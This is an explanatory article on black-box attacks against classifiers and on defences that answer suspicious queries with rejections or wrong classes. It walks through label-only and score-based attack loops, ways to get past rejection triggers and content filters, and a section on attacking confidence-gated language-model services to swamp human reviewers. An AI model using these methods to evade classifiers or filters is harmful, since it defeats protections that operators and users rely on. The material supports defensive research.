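# Rejection and misdirection as classifier outputs: what a black-box attacker learns from them

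## What does a black-box attacker learn from one answer?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort files into malware and harmless software, or posts into permitted and forbidden content. Many classifiers run on a company's servers, and outsiders can use them only through an interface that takes an input and returns an answer. A black-box attacker has only this access and cannot see the classifier's parameters (the numbers set during training) or its training data. A query is one input together with its answer.

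The operator controls what the interface returns, so the answer itself can serve as a defence. For a suspicious query, the interface can return the true output, a rejection, or misdirection. A rejection is an answer that names no class, such as NULL or "don't know". Misdirection is an answer meant to mislead, for instance a class that the classifier's own computation has ruled out. How much any of these hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker would have done with the true output.

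A classifier computes a score for each class, which is its probability or confidence for that class, and picks the class with the highest score. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted the classifiers' interfaces into three kinds by how much of this information they return. Some return only the hard label, which is the name of the top class. Some return scores for the leading classes; the company Clarifai, for example, returned at most 200. Others return every score.

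Attackers want one of two things from these answers. The first is an adversarial example, an input that the classifier gets wrong after a change so slight that a person would still classify it as before. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal definition, which is any x′ with f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original input, y is its true class, f returns the hard label and ε caps the size of the change. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

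The other aim is to copy the model. The attacker sends many inputs, records the answers and trains a substitute on the pairs. The substitute may be useful in itself, and it can also serve the first aim. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes earlier attacks that build adversarial examples on a substitute and rely on them to fool the original too.

### The attacker's loop

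The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top class changes. Deep inside a class, every small change to an input returns the same hard label, so an attacker who sees only labels learns nothing there about which changes help. Label-only attacks (the literature also calls them decision-based or hard-label attacks) therefore do their work at the boundary. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that most of them follow one blueprint. In HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, it runs like this:

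1. Find the boundary. The attacker takes the original input and some other input that the classifier already puts in a wrong class, and searches the line between them for the point where the label changes. Each query needs to reveal only which side of the boundary its input is on.
2. Estimate the boundary's direction. From that point the attacker sends a batch of copies, each shifted slightly at random. Shifts that yield a wrong class count as +1 and the rest as −1, and the average of the shifts, with those signs, points roughly straight across the boundary.
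3. Step. The attacker moves that way, halving the step until the new point still gets a wrong class. Then the search along the line to the original starts again, and it should now meet the boundary closer to the original.

The loop ends when the change is small enough or the attacker runs out of queries. Most of the queries go to estimating the direction. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against ResNet-50, a 2015 image network that is still a standard test target, 93% of the queries were single checks of shifted inputs and 7% were used to measure distances.

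A score-based attacker doesn't have to find the decision boundary first. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) defines the attacker's loss as a margin: the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker submits a changed input and keeps the change only if the margin fell. The attack has succeeded once the margin is below zero. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version that changes square patches at random positions. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes, alongside Square Attack, a different family that also uses the size of each rise or fall in the loss. These attacks try many small random shifts and weight each by the change it causes to estimate the slope of the loss.

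Random-search attacks such as Square Attack use each new score only to check whether the loss fell, which gives them no more information than a label would. Their advantage is that they can make this check at any input, while a label is informative only near the decision boundary.

It has become less clear how many queries that advantage saves. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) states that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. But *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a label-only attack that fooled ResNet-50 on 66% of 200 test images within 100 queries each, when it could change each pixel by up to 5% of its range. Against commercial image-labelling services, it needed about 10 to 20 queries. The figure of thousands therefore looks out of date as a general rule,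 though it may still hold for harder goals, since these attacks were untargeted and had a fairly loose cap on the change. Existing attacks also don't always exploit the extra information in scores. Suya and colleagues found that, in targeted attacks where the interface returned the top class with its score, a label-only attack mostly beat the best score-based one they could build.

### Ten answers on one line

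What an attacker learns from one answer is easiest to see in the search for the boundary. In this example, the original input, a cat, is at position 0 on a line, and an input that the classifier labels "dog" is at position 1. The label changes at 0.30, but the attacker doesn't know this.

The attacker queries the midpoint, 0.5. The label is "dog", so the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. The next midpoint, 0.25, gives "cat", which leaves 0.25 to 0.5. Then 0.375 gives "dog", which leaves 0.25 to 0.375. Every truthful label halves the interval, so it gives the attacker one bit. Ten labels narrow the interval to 1/1024 of its original length, which places the boundary between 0.2998 and 0.3008. Ten is realistic, since Debenedetti and colleagues note that many attacks stop at a precision of about one thousandth.

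If the query at 0.25 returns a rejection, the attacker loses one query but still knows that the boundary lies between 0 and 0.5. A second query just beside 0.25 may well get a label, and after ten queries the interval is then about 1/512 long instead of 1/1024. Three rejections among the ten would leave seven halvings and an interval about 1/128 long. Rejections slow the search, but they don't lead the attacker to believe anything false, because the interval always contains the boundary.

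That holds for rejections unrelated to the boundary. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies a learner who searches for a boundary by querying a source that sometimes abstains. In one example, the source abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, so an abstention carries no information about where in that stretch the boundary lies. In another, the rate climbs towards the boundary, from 50% at a distance of 0.25 to 80% at 0.04, so a run of abstentions suggests the learner is getting close. A classifier that rejects whatever it is unsure of also tends to reject more often near the boundary.

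A wrong class instead sends the search to the wrong place. If the query at 0.25 returns "dog", the attacker discards everything above 0.25, including the true boundary. The eight remaining queries all return the class the classifier computes, "cat", and the search narrows to the interval from 0.2490 to 0.2500, which is as narrow as before. The attacker then mistakes the input at 0.25 for an adversarial example, although the classifier computes "cat" for it.

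If the classifier had instead given the wrong class at the first query, answering "cat" for 0.5, the search would have ended just above 0.5. The attacker would then have an input that does fool the classifier, but with a change two thirds larger than necessary, which may be too large to pass unnoticed. A single wrong answer at query k can misplace the boundary by up to 1/2ᵏ of the line, so early errors matter most and an error at the tenth query hardly matters.

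A careful attacker can catch the wrong answer. Eight identical labels in a row are suspicious, and one more query at 0.251 would return "cat" and contradict the "dog" at 0.25. But if the interface returns "dog" for every input in that neighbourhood, the extra query will return "dog" too, and the attacker will see no contradiction.

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured how random wrong labels affect the full loop. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, they replaced 5% of the labels with a random other class. The median change HopSkipJump needed rose from 0.006 to 0.022, and with 10% replaced it rose to 0.036. Sending every query three times and taking the majority label reduced these figures to 0.007 and 0.013, respectively. Their own attack estimates the error rate as it runs and adds queries where needed. Its median change stayed at 0.006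 throughout, and it used fewer than half as many queries as the triple vote.

Random wrong answers harm the search for the boundary much more than the estimate of the direction. With a 5% error rate, ten queries of interval-halving have a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong answer, and one is enough to make the search go wrong. The direction estimate tolerates errors better because it averages many answers. By the sample-size formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, if a share p of the yes/no answers is flipped, the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many shifted inputs for an equally good estimate, which at 5% is only 23% more. HopSkipJump uses only a small part of its queries to find the boundary, so an attacker can protect that step by repeating them. The results collected in *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) imply that random errors increase the number of queries a search needs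 without making it impossible.

These experiments used small images and independent errors, so sending the same input again produced a newly drawn answer. An operator who deliberately chooses the wrong class has no reason to vary it between queries, so the success of majority voting on MNIST is weak evidence about defences that return the same wrong class every time.

### The trigger and the answer

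Every defence of this kind has a trigger, the rule that decides which queries get a special answer, and the special answer itself. The two can be chosen separately. Feng and colleagues make this distinction for stateful defences, whose trigger compares each query with stored earlier ones. A similarity procedure measures how close the new query is to an old one, and an action function decides how to respond. Of the four defences they examined, one bans the user's account and three reject the query. The similarity check doesn't dictate either response, and the same check could equally be used to trigger a wrong class.

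Other triggers include a low top score, an out-of-distribution input (one unlike the data the classifier was trained to handle), and chance. Some defences have no selective trigger. Fu and colleagues propose one that changes the scores on every query but leaves the top label the same. They say it neither helps nor hurts against an attacker who uses only labels.

Either answer can be paired with any trigger, but the answer affects how much an attacker learns about the trigger. An attacker who gets a rejection knows that the trigger has fired and can use that to map the rule, which is how Feng and colleagues got past stateful defences. A wrong class looks like any other label, so the attacker has to find the inconsistency before they can do the same.

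### Measuring attacks and defences

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed within a query budget, which is the number of queries allowed per attempt. The rate means little without the budget. The attack of Liu and colleagues succeeded against ResNet-50 on 55% of images with a budget of 50 queries, 92% with 500 and all of them with 3,000. Average query counts can also mislead, because researchers often compute them over successful attempts only. In the same tests, one older attack had a median of 8 queries at a budget of 1,000 but failed on 78% of the images.

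A budget also counts all queries equally. Debenedetti and colleagues object that in a content filter, a "forbidden" answer can lose the attacker an account, while a "permitted" one has almost no consequence. Halving the interval produces "forbidden" about half the time. To avoid this, an attacker can start from the permitted end of the line and move towards the original in steps of 1/1024 of its length. That takes up to 1,024 queries, but only the last returns "forbidden", and it locates the boundary as precisely as ten halvings do. A coarse pass followed by a fine one reaches the same precision with about 64 queries, two of which return "forbidden". A defence that doubles an attacker's query count may therefore change very little if the added queries return "permitted".

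Rejection also leaves some honest users without a class. Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on inputs that nobody has manipulated, and coverage is the share of inputs for which it gives a class instead of a rejection. Readers need both figures, because a classifier that rejects 10 of 100 honest inputs and gets 85 of the other 90 right is 94% accurate on the inputs it answers, but only 85 of the 100 inputs get a correct class.

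A false positive is an honest user's query that the trigger treats as an attack. Rejecting it lowers coverage, but the user at least knows to try again or ask a person. If the classifier returns a wrong class instead, clean accuracy falls and the user has no way to tell that the answer is wrong.

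## When should a classifier refuse to answer?

The oldest rule for when to reject, which goes back to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970, weighs the penalty for leaving a user without a class against the penalty for an error. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) sets out the usual penalties, which are 1 for a wrong class, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct class.

Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c. If the top class is right with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore reject when 1 − p > c, or equivalently when p < 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. If a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two classes, p is always at least ½, so rejecting never reduces the expected loss once c reaches ½. If c is 0, a classifier can avoid all loss by rejecting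 every input.

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, write a classifier with this option in a general form:

- return f(x) if M(x) ≥ t
- return "don't know" if M(x) < t

Here f is the ordinary classifier, M measures how certain f is about the input x, and t is a threshold. The combination is called a selective classifier. Chow's rule is the case where M is the probability of the top class and t is 1 − c. The designs below differ mostly in their choice of M, and all of them process each input independently of earlier queries.

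### A threshold on confidence

Chow's rule assumes that p is the real probability of being right. A classifier can supply only its own confidence, the score of its top class, and an attacker looks for inputs where that confidence differs from p. Pang and colleagues tested a confidence threshold on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of the images the classifier got right. On ordinary images, accuracy rose from 95.4% with every image answered to 98.4% among those the threshold let through. On adversarial examples, accuracy was about 0.2% with or without the threshold. Networks with standard training tend to be as confident about adversarial examples as about ordinary images, so a threshold lets both through.

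Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples labelled with their true classes, helps somewhat. A network trained this way classified 53.6% of attacked images correctly. With the rejection threshold, it was right on 57.2% of the attacked images it answered. However, its accuracy on ordinary images was only 82.7% before any rejection.

The attacker in these tests used the network's parameters. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested confidence thresholds against black-box attackers. Its targets were typed decision models, a new kind of language model that picks from a fixed set of answers and reports a confidence instead of writing text. Services that use these models often act on an answer automatically if its confidence passes a threshold, and send the other cases to a person.

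The tests used questions that Jev, the best-known of these models, had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. When the researchers sent the same questions again without an attack, 99.4% of the answers passed a gate at 0.8, and none of those were wrong. Under attack, 58.7% passed and 23.5% of those were wrong, so 13.8% of attacked requests ended in a wrong automatic action. That rate ranged from 2.5% to 33.3% across the twelve models tested. Raising the gate to 0.99 cut Jev's rate to about 3%, but then only 37.7% of the answers passed.

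The attack also did damage through the requests that Jev's gate stopped. At 0.8, a person had to handle 41.3% of all requests, and the service would otherwise have handled nearly all of those correctly on its own. This would serve an attacker who wants to overwhelm the reviewers.

### Two confidence measures

Pang and colleagues try to fix the threshold by adding a second measure. They start from true confidence, their term for the score the classifier gives to the correct class. Suppose the classifier's confidence in its top class is above ½. If the top class is correct, true confidence is that same score, so it is also above ½. If the top class is wrong, the correct class gets at most the remainder, which is less than ½. So whenever confidence is above ½, true confidence separates every right answer from every wrong one, whether or not an attacker has changed the input.

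The catch is that nobody knows the correct class when a query arrives. The method therefore trains a small extra network, A, whose output lies between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the confidence to estimate true confidence. The product is called rectified confidence:

R(x) = confidence(x) × A(x)

The ideal value of A is true confidence divided by confidence. This ratio is 1 when the classifier is right. By the main theorem, if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, for some ξ below 1, and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), then R is above ½ for every right answer and below ½ for every wrong one.

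For example, suppose the classifier labels an image of a cat "dog" with a confidence of 0.8 and gives "cat" a score of 0.15. The ideal A is 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19. If ξ is 0.2, A can be off by up to 0.1, so R is at most about 0.23 and the classifier rejects the image. For an image of a dog that the classifier labels correctly with the same confidence, the ideal A is 1 and R is at least 0.72.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the operator can't tell how large A's error is on a particular query without knowing the correct class, and an attacker can search for inputs where the error is large. The measured gains are also small. With changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, rectified confidence on its own gave 58.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.3% for plain confidence. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues retested the method in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness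 with Rejection* (2023), using attacks designed to fool the classifier and get past the rejection rule at the same time. At the attack strength used in training, the method did slightly worse than a plain threshold on all three image sets tested.

### A NULL class

Another option is to make rejection one of the classes that the network learns. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, did this with a class called NULL. They wanted to stop transferred attacks, the kind that attackers build on a substitute. Training has three steps:

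1. Train the network on ordinary images for one pass through the data. Without this, the adversarial examples in the later steps would look nothing like those for a finished network.
2. Measure how much change it takes to fool the network. A simulated attack alters validation images one pixel at a time until the network gets them wrong. The NULL probability for a given share of altered pixels is the fraction of images that the attack has fooled by that point. If altering 5% of the pixels is enough for 40% of the images, then an image with 5% of its pixels altered gets a NULL probability of 0.4.
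3. Train for another 200 passes, using the ordinary image half the time and an altered version the other half. The number of altered pixels is random, up to the point where the NULL probability reaches 1. The network learns to give NULL the probability from step 2 and to divide the rest among the real classes, with most of it going to the true one.

The NULL probability therefore rises with the size of the change, though it follows the measured curve and isn't strictly proportional. If it is p, the true class gets q(1 − p), where the researchers tuned q to 0.9 for the digits of MNIST and 0.6 for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. A network that matched these targets exactly would return NULL once p exceeded q/(1 + q), which is 0.47 for the digits and 0.375 for the signs. Below that point it would still return the true class, so the method trains the network to classify slightly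 changed images correctly and reject heavily changed ones.

The attackers trained their substitute for the MNIST digit classifier on only 100 labelled images. Against an undefended network, 66% of their examples produced the wrong class they wanted when they changed a digit by 10% of the maximum possible amount, and 78% did at 20%. With NULL labelling, no transferred attack on MNIST succeeded. On GTSRB, the success rate was near zero for attacks that altered only a few pixels and below 10% for attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. The attacks that succeeded used medium-sized changes.

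Accuracy for honest users barely changed. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.46%, compared with 99.35% for a plain network of the same structure. On GTSRB it was 97.37%, compared with 97.77%.

Some of the attackers could also query the defended network while training their substitute, but this hardly helped them because most of their queries returned NULL. Every attack in these tests used a substitute, and none searched for the decision boundary of the NULL network itself, as HopSkipJump does, so we can infer little from the results about attackers who do. The tests also used small images and a network from 2017.

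### A separate detector

An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and add a separate detector that checks only for signs of an attack. The detector might be another network or a statistical test on the classifier's internal values. In the general form above, M is then the detector's output.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten recent detectors and concluded that researchers had greatly underestimated how hard it is to detect adversarial examples. Detection had looked easier than building a classifier that gets these inputs right, but the properties that were supposed to distinguish adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence was in place.

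*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) tries to prove that a detector will abstain. Its method, SPADE, uses distances inside the network, which turns each image into a list of numbers and tends to place images of one class close together. For each class, SPADE measures how far the training images lie from their neighbours and fits a distribution to the largest of these distances. If the network labels a new image "dog" but the image lies further from the training images of dogs than nearly all real dog images do, the classifier abstains.

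The proof runs as follows. Suppose an attacker changes a cat from the training set so that the network labels it "dog" and SPADE accepts it. The changed image must then lie near the dogs. If cats and dogs are far apart inside the network, the attack must have moved the image a long way. SPADE's theorem assumes that a change of size r to the input moves the image inside the network by at most K × r. The attacker's change must therefore be at least

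(distance between the two classes − largest distance that SPADE accepts) / K

with a probability that the operator sets in advance. The classifier abstains on any smaller change that would give a wrong class.

So the guarantee covers only small changes, and the larger K is, the smaller they have to be. The experiments are also discouraging. They used FGSM, a simple single-step attack, and didn't test an attacker who knew about SPADE. To catch 95% of these adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, SPADE had to reject 54% of honest images. A plain nearest-neighbour distance, which has no guarantee, had the same false positive rate.

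### Buffer zones

A buffer zone is a strip along the decision boundary where the classifier rejects inputs instead of assigning them a class. In the earlier line search example, the label changed from "cat" to "dog" at 0.30. With a buffer of 0.05 on each side, the classifier would reject everything between 0.25 and 0.35. An attacker would then have to continue to 0.35 instead of stopping just past 0.30, which would make the change easier to notice.

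Chen, Raghuram and colleagues define the buffer as all inputs that have an input of a different class within a set distance. Suppose every unmodified input lies at least ¾ε from the boundary, where ε is the cap on the attacker's change, and the buffer reaches ¼ε to each side. The largest allowed change moves an input at most ¼ε past the boundary, which is still inside the buffer, so the classifier rejects it. Inputs changed by less than ½ε don't reach the buffer and still get the right class. Without the buffer, every input between ¾ε and ε from the boundary would be open to attack.

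Nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary in a deep network, so the practical version runs a short attack on every query, with 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. If the attack finds a different class within the chosen radius, the classifier rejects the query. The radius is set so that the classifier rejects about 1% of correctly classified validation images on MNIST and about 5% on CIFAR-10. Many of the other rejected images are ones the network would have misclassified, since errors tend to lie near the boundary.

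The extra steps mean that every query takes more computation to answer. An adaptive attacker can also use a rejection as a sign that the boundary is close.

### When does a rejection count as a success?

Research on these defences usually measures robust error with rejection. It is the share of test inputs x, with true class y, for which at least one of these holds:

- f(x) ≠ y, so the classifier gets the unchanged input wrong or rejects it
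- some x′ within distance ε of x gets a class other than y

A classifier can't do well on this measure by rejecting everything, because rejecting an unchanged input is an error. Rejecting a changed input is always fine, however small the change.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object to that last part. A car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over, even though it could have read the sign correctly. Their main example is CCAT, a 2020 training method that uses a confidence threshold. On MNIST, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images, and its robust accuracy by the usual measure was 75.5% against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made CCAT reject the image.

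That figure is based on the worst change an attacker could find, so it doesn't mean that ordinary camera noise would cause rejections. It matters when someone wants the classifier to stop answering, like the attackers who send cases to human reviewers.

Their alternative is a loss that also charges for rejections. If r is the size of the change, rejecting costs ℓ(r), which is highest for an unchanged input and never rises as r grows. They use two versions:

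- Step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 for larger changes
- Ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

The total robust loss is the average, over all inputs, of the loss from the attacker's most damaging change within ε. That loss is 1 if the change leads to a wrong class and ℓ(r) if it leads to a rejection. With α₀ = 0, the step version reduces to the usual measure. With the ramp version and t = 2, rejecting an input that the attacker has changed by ε/2 gives a loss of 0.25.

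The table gives the step loss (lower is better) for four designs, first with no penalty for rejecting changed inputs and then with a penalty for rejecting inputs changed by up to a tenth of the cap. The attackers knew the parameters and the defence.

| Design | MNIST, free | MNIST, charged | CIFAR-10, free | CIFAR-10, charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.501 |
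| Coupled measures | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| CCAT | 0.168 | 1.000 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Buffer zone | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The penalty makes CCAT much worse and barely affects the others. The objection is therefore right about what the usual measure can hide, but most of these designs weren't benefiting from it. The ramp changes the ranking in one case. With t = 2, the buffer zone's loss on MNIST rises to 0.133, compared with 0.097 for the plain threshold, because the buffer rejects many larger changes that a network can still classify correctly. Which design is better depends on how heavily rejections are penalized, as in Chow's rule.

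The buffer zone has the lowest loss in every column, but on CIFAR-10 an attacker with full knowledge still beats it on 43% of the images.

### Why large gains from rejection are suspect

Rejecting an adversarial example seems much easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is limited. Given any classifier with a reject option that is robust up to distance ε, one can build a classifier without that option that is robust up to ε/2. The new classifier makes no more errors than the old one, on honest inputs or under attack. It works like this:

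1. Run the original classifier on the input. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it doesn't reject, and return the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random class.

To see why this works, suppose the original classifier is robust on a clean input x, meaning that it accepts x and, within ε of x, either rejects or gives the right class. Let x̂ be a changed version of x at most ε/2 away. If the classifier gives x̂ a class, that class is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, since x is one. Any input the search finds is accepted and at most ε from x, so the class it returns is correct.

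The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects every input within ε/2 of the classifier's decision boundary, including clean inputs, so its clean accuracy can fall to the original classifier's robust accuracy.

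Readers can use the theorem to check claims about rejection by comparing the claimed accuracy at ε with the best known accuracy of an ordinary classifier at ε/2. One 2019 paper claimed 75% accuracy at a distance of 2.9 for its CIFAR-10 detector. If that were true, it would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier of 2021 reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, though none of the 12 papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most of these papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector, and later attacks broke some of the detectors.

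Testing against adaptive attackers didn't always prevent implausible claims of robustness. One detector from 2021 that had passed such a test was claimed to be robust on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn one digit into another.

Results for defences with a mathematical proof of robustness fit the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, the best proven accuracy for a classifier was 39% against changes of size 4/255, and a detector had a proven accuracy of 37% at 8/255. This suggests that rejection can realistically help a defence withstand changes about twice as large. That is still useful, and the detector was efficient enough to run.

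A larger gain is still possible under the theorem, because nobody knows how to do the search in Step 2 efficiently for a deep network. A good detector might therefore exist even if no practical classifier of matching strength does. Tramèr doubts that this helps much, because the evidence suggests that the main obstacle to robustness is a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no extra data. He offers this as a reason for scepticism, not a proof. The theorem's proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a sticker-like patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey it.

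The gap is larger for black-box attacks, because robust error depends on whether a fooling input exists within ε and not on how many queries it takes to find one. A defence could have 100% robust error and still force an attacker to make many queries. The theorem also treats the detector as a function of a single input, so it doesn't cover a trigger that compares each query with earlier ones.

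## Which tells an attacker less, a rejection or a wrong answer?

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, and its operator replaces each answer with probability p. The replacement is either a rejection or the opposite class. Chance alone decides which answers the operator replaces, so a rejection has no connection with the input. If both classes seem equally likely to the attacker beforehand, one query yields on average:

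- 1 − p bits, if the replacements are rejections
- 1 − H(p) bits, if the replacements are the opposite class and nothing marks them as wrong

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a yes/no event with probability p. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when p is ½.

With rejections, the attacker still receives a share 1 − p of the answers unaltered and knows which ones they are. When the operator gives wrong answers instead, the attacker always gets a class but never knows whether it has been reversed. This uncertainty reduces the information in each answer from the 1 bit that a truthful answer would give to 1 − H(p) bits.

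| Share of answers replaced | Bits per query, rejections | Bits per query, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.28 |

Locating a boundary among 1,024 positions takes 10 bits of information. If the operator replaces 11% of the answers with rejections, the attacker needs at least about 11 queries on average, compared with about 20 if the replacements are wrong answers. At 20%, the minimums are about 13 and 36.

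Wrong answers therefore hide more from the attacker than rejections do at the same rate, but a random trigger also replaces the answers that honest users receive. To halve the attacker's information, the operator has to give honest users either 50 rejections or 11 wrong answers in every 100 queries. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, as in Chow's rule, rejecting gives the lower total loss only when each rejection has a loss below 0.22.

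More wrong answers don't always give the attacker less information. A two-class system that is always wrong has p = 1, and the formula gives 1 bit per query, the same as for a system that is always right. An attacker can discover this with a single query whose correct answer is obvious, then reverse every answer. Wrong answers hide the most at p = ½, where the system's answers are random and therefore useless to honest users too. Above about p = 0.77, rejections give the attacker less information than wrong answers do.

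If a system gives wrong answers only to certain queries and the attacker can work out which ones, a wrong answer reveals as much as a correct one when there are only two classes. It can reveal less when there are more. A correct answer about ten equally likely classes gives 3.3 bits, while a wrong class picked at random from the other nine rules out only one class, which gives 0.15 bits. But if the system uses a different fixed substitute for each class, such as always returning "dog" for a cat, the attacker can again decode the answers.

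### Searching with wrong answers

Unlike ordinary interval-halving, a noisy binary search never discards a position for good. It gives each possible position of the boundary a probability and works like this:

1. Query the point that has half of the total probability on each side.
2. Multiply the probability of every position that fits the answer by 1 − p, and that of every other position by p. Rescale so that the total is 1 again.
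3. Repeat until a short enough interval holds nearly all the probability.

Suppose the line has a cat at 0 and a dog at 1, and p is 0.11. The first query, at 0.5, returns "dog". The boundary now has an 89% chance of being below 0.5 and an 11% chance of being above it. The attacker next queries 0.281, which splits the probability in half. If that query returns "cat", the chance that the boundary is above 0.5 rises from 11% to 20%, since a boundary there would also explain the answer. If the "dog" at 0.5 was wrong, later answers will keep raising that chance until the search returns to the region above 0.5.

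Step 1 makes both answers equally likely, so each query yields the full 1 − H(p) bits on average. The errors must be independent, and the attacker needs an estimate of p. The attack of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimates p as it runs.

An operator might instead lie a fixed number of times, at well-chosen moments. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, recounts a puzzle about this by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam. One person thinks of a number between one and a million, and another tries to find it with yes/no questions. Twenty questions are enough if every answer is true. Ulam asked how many are needed if the first person may lie once or twice.

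If the first person may refuse to answer once, 21 questions are enough, because a refusal uses up only one question. Allowing one lie instead requires more questions. With q questions and at most one lie, each number can produce q + 1 different sequences of answers, one without a lie and one for each place where the lie might come. No two numbers may share a sequence, so a million numbers require at least (q + 1) million sequences, and q answers provide only 2^q. With 24 questions there are 16.8 million sequences, fewer than the 25 million required. The questioner therefore needs at least 25 questions, five more than if lies were not allowed.

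The operator's freedom to time the lies also matters, because early errors set the attacker back most. Bshouty distinguishes between a limit on the overall share of lies and a limit that applies at every point. An operator who may lie in 10% of 100 answers overall can lie in all of the first ten, but in at most one of them if the 10% limit applies at every point.

### Omissions and errors in learning theory

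An attacker who wants to copy a classifier has to recover the whole rule, not just one boundary point. The attacker's queries are what learning theorists call membership queries, in which a learner names an input and a teacher says whether it belongs to the class. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) studies what happens when an adversary picks a limited set of inputs on which the teacher answers "I don't know" or gives the wrong answer.

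They were responding to a practical failure from 1992, when Lang and Baum tried to teach a neural network to read handwritten digits by asking people about inputs that the learning algorithm chose. The algorithm often chose something like a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were too inconsistent to use.

Angluin and colleagues note that any class of rules a learner can recover efficiently despite wrong answers can also be recovered despite omissions. Suppose a learner has a method that tolerates wrong answers on a certain number of inputs, and the teacher omits no more than that number. Whenever the teacher says "I don't know", the learner records "no". Some of these entries will be wrong, but only on omitted inputs, so there are few enough errors for the method to still find the rule.

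So if rejecting some set of inputs makes efficient copying impossible, giving wrong answers on the same inputs can too. The reverse was an open question in 1997. The paper describes one class of rules for which the number of queries needed with wrong answers isn't bounded by any polynomial in the number needed with rejections, although both numbers grow exponentially with the number of affected inputs.

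However, a learner can often work out the rule despite wrong answers. Angluin and colleagues give efficient methods for learning decision trees and finite automata, among others, even when an adversary chooses where the errors go. The methods may take longer as the number of errors grows. They also require that the learner can propose a complete rule and get back either a confirmation or an input on which the rule is wrong. A classifier's interface doesn't offer this, so an attacker can only approximate it by testing their copy of the classifier on inputs whose class they already know.

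In *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries*, Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1997) show how to learn the intersection of two half-spaces (a region that two flat boundaries cut out) when every answer near the boundary may be wrong but answers elsewhere are correct. The method works because typical inputs don't fall near the boundary. Misdirection there may therefore do little to stop an attacker from copying the classifier's behaviour on ordinary inputs. It is a bigger problem for an attacker who wants an adversarial example with the smallest possible change.

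### When the same query gets the same answer

All of this depends on whether repeating a query gets a new random draw. Angluin and colleagues call answers persistent if the same input always gets the same answer. The majority voting that helped HopSkipJump on MNIST works only if errors aren't persistent. Rejections that aren't persistent are an even weaker defense, because one truthful answer gives the attacker the label. If a classifier rejects at random half the time, an attacker needs two tries on average to get a label.

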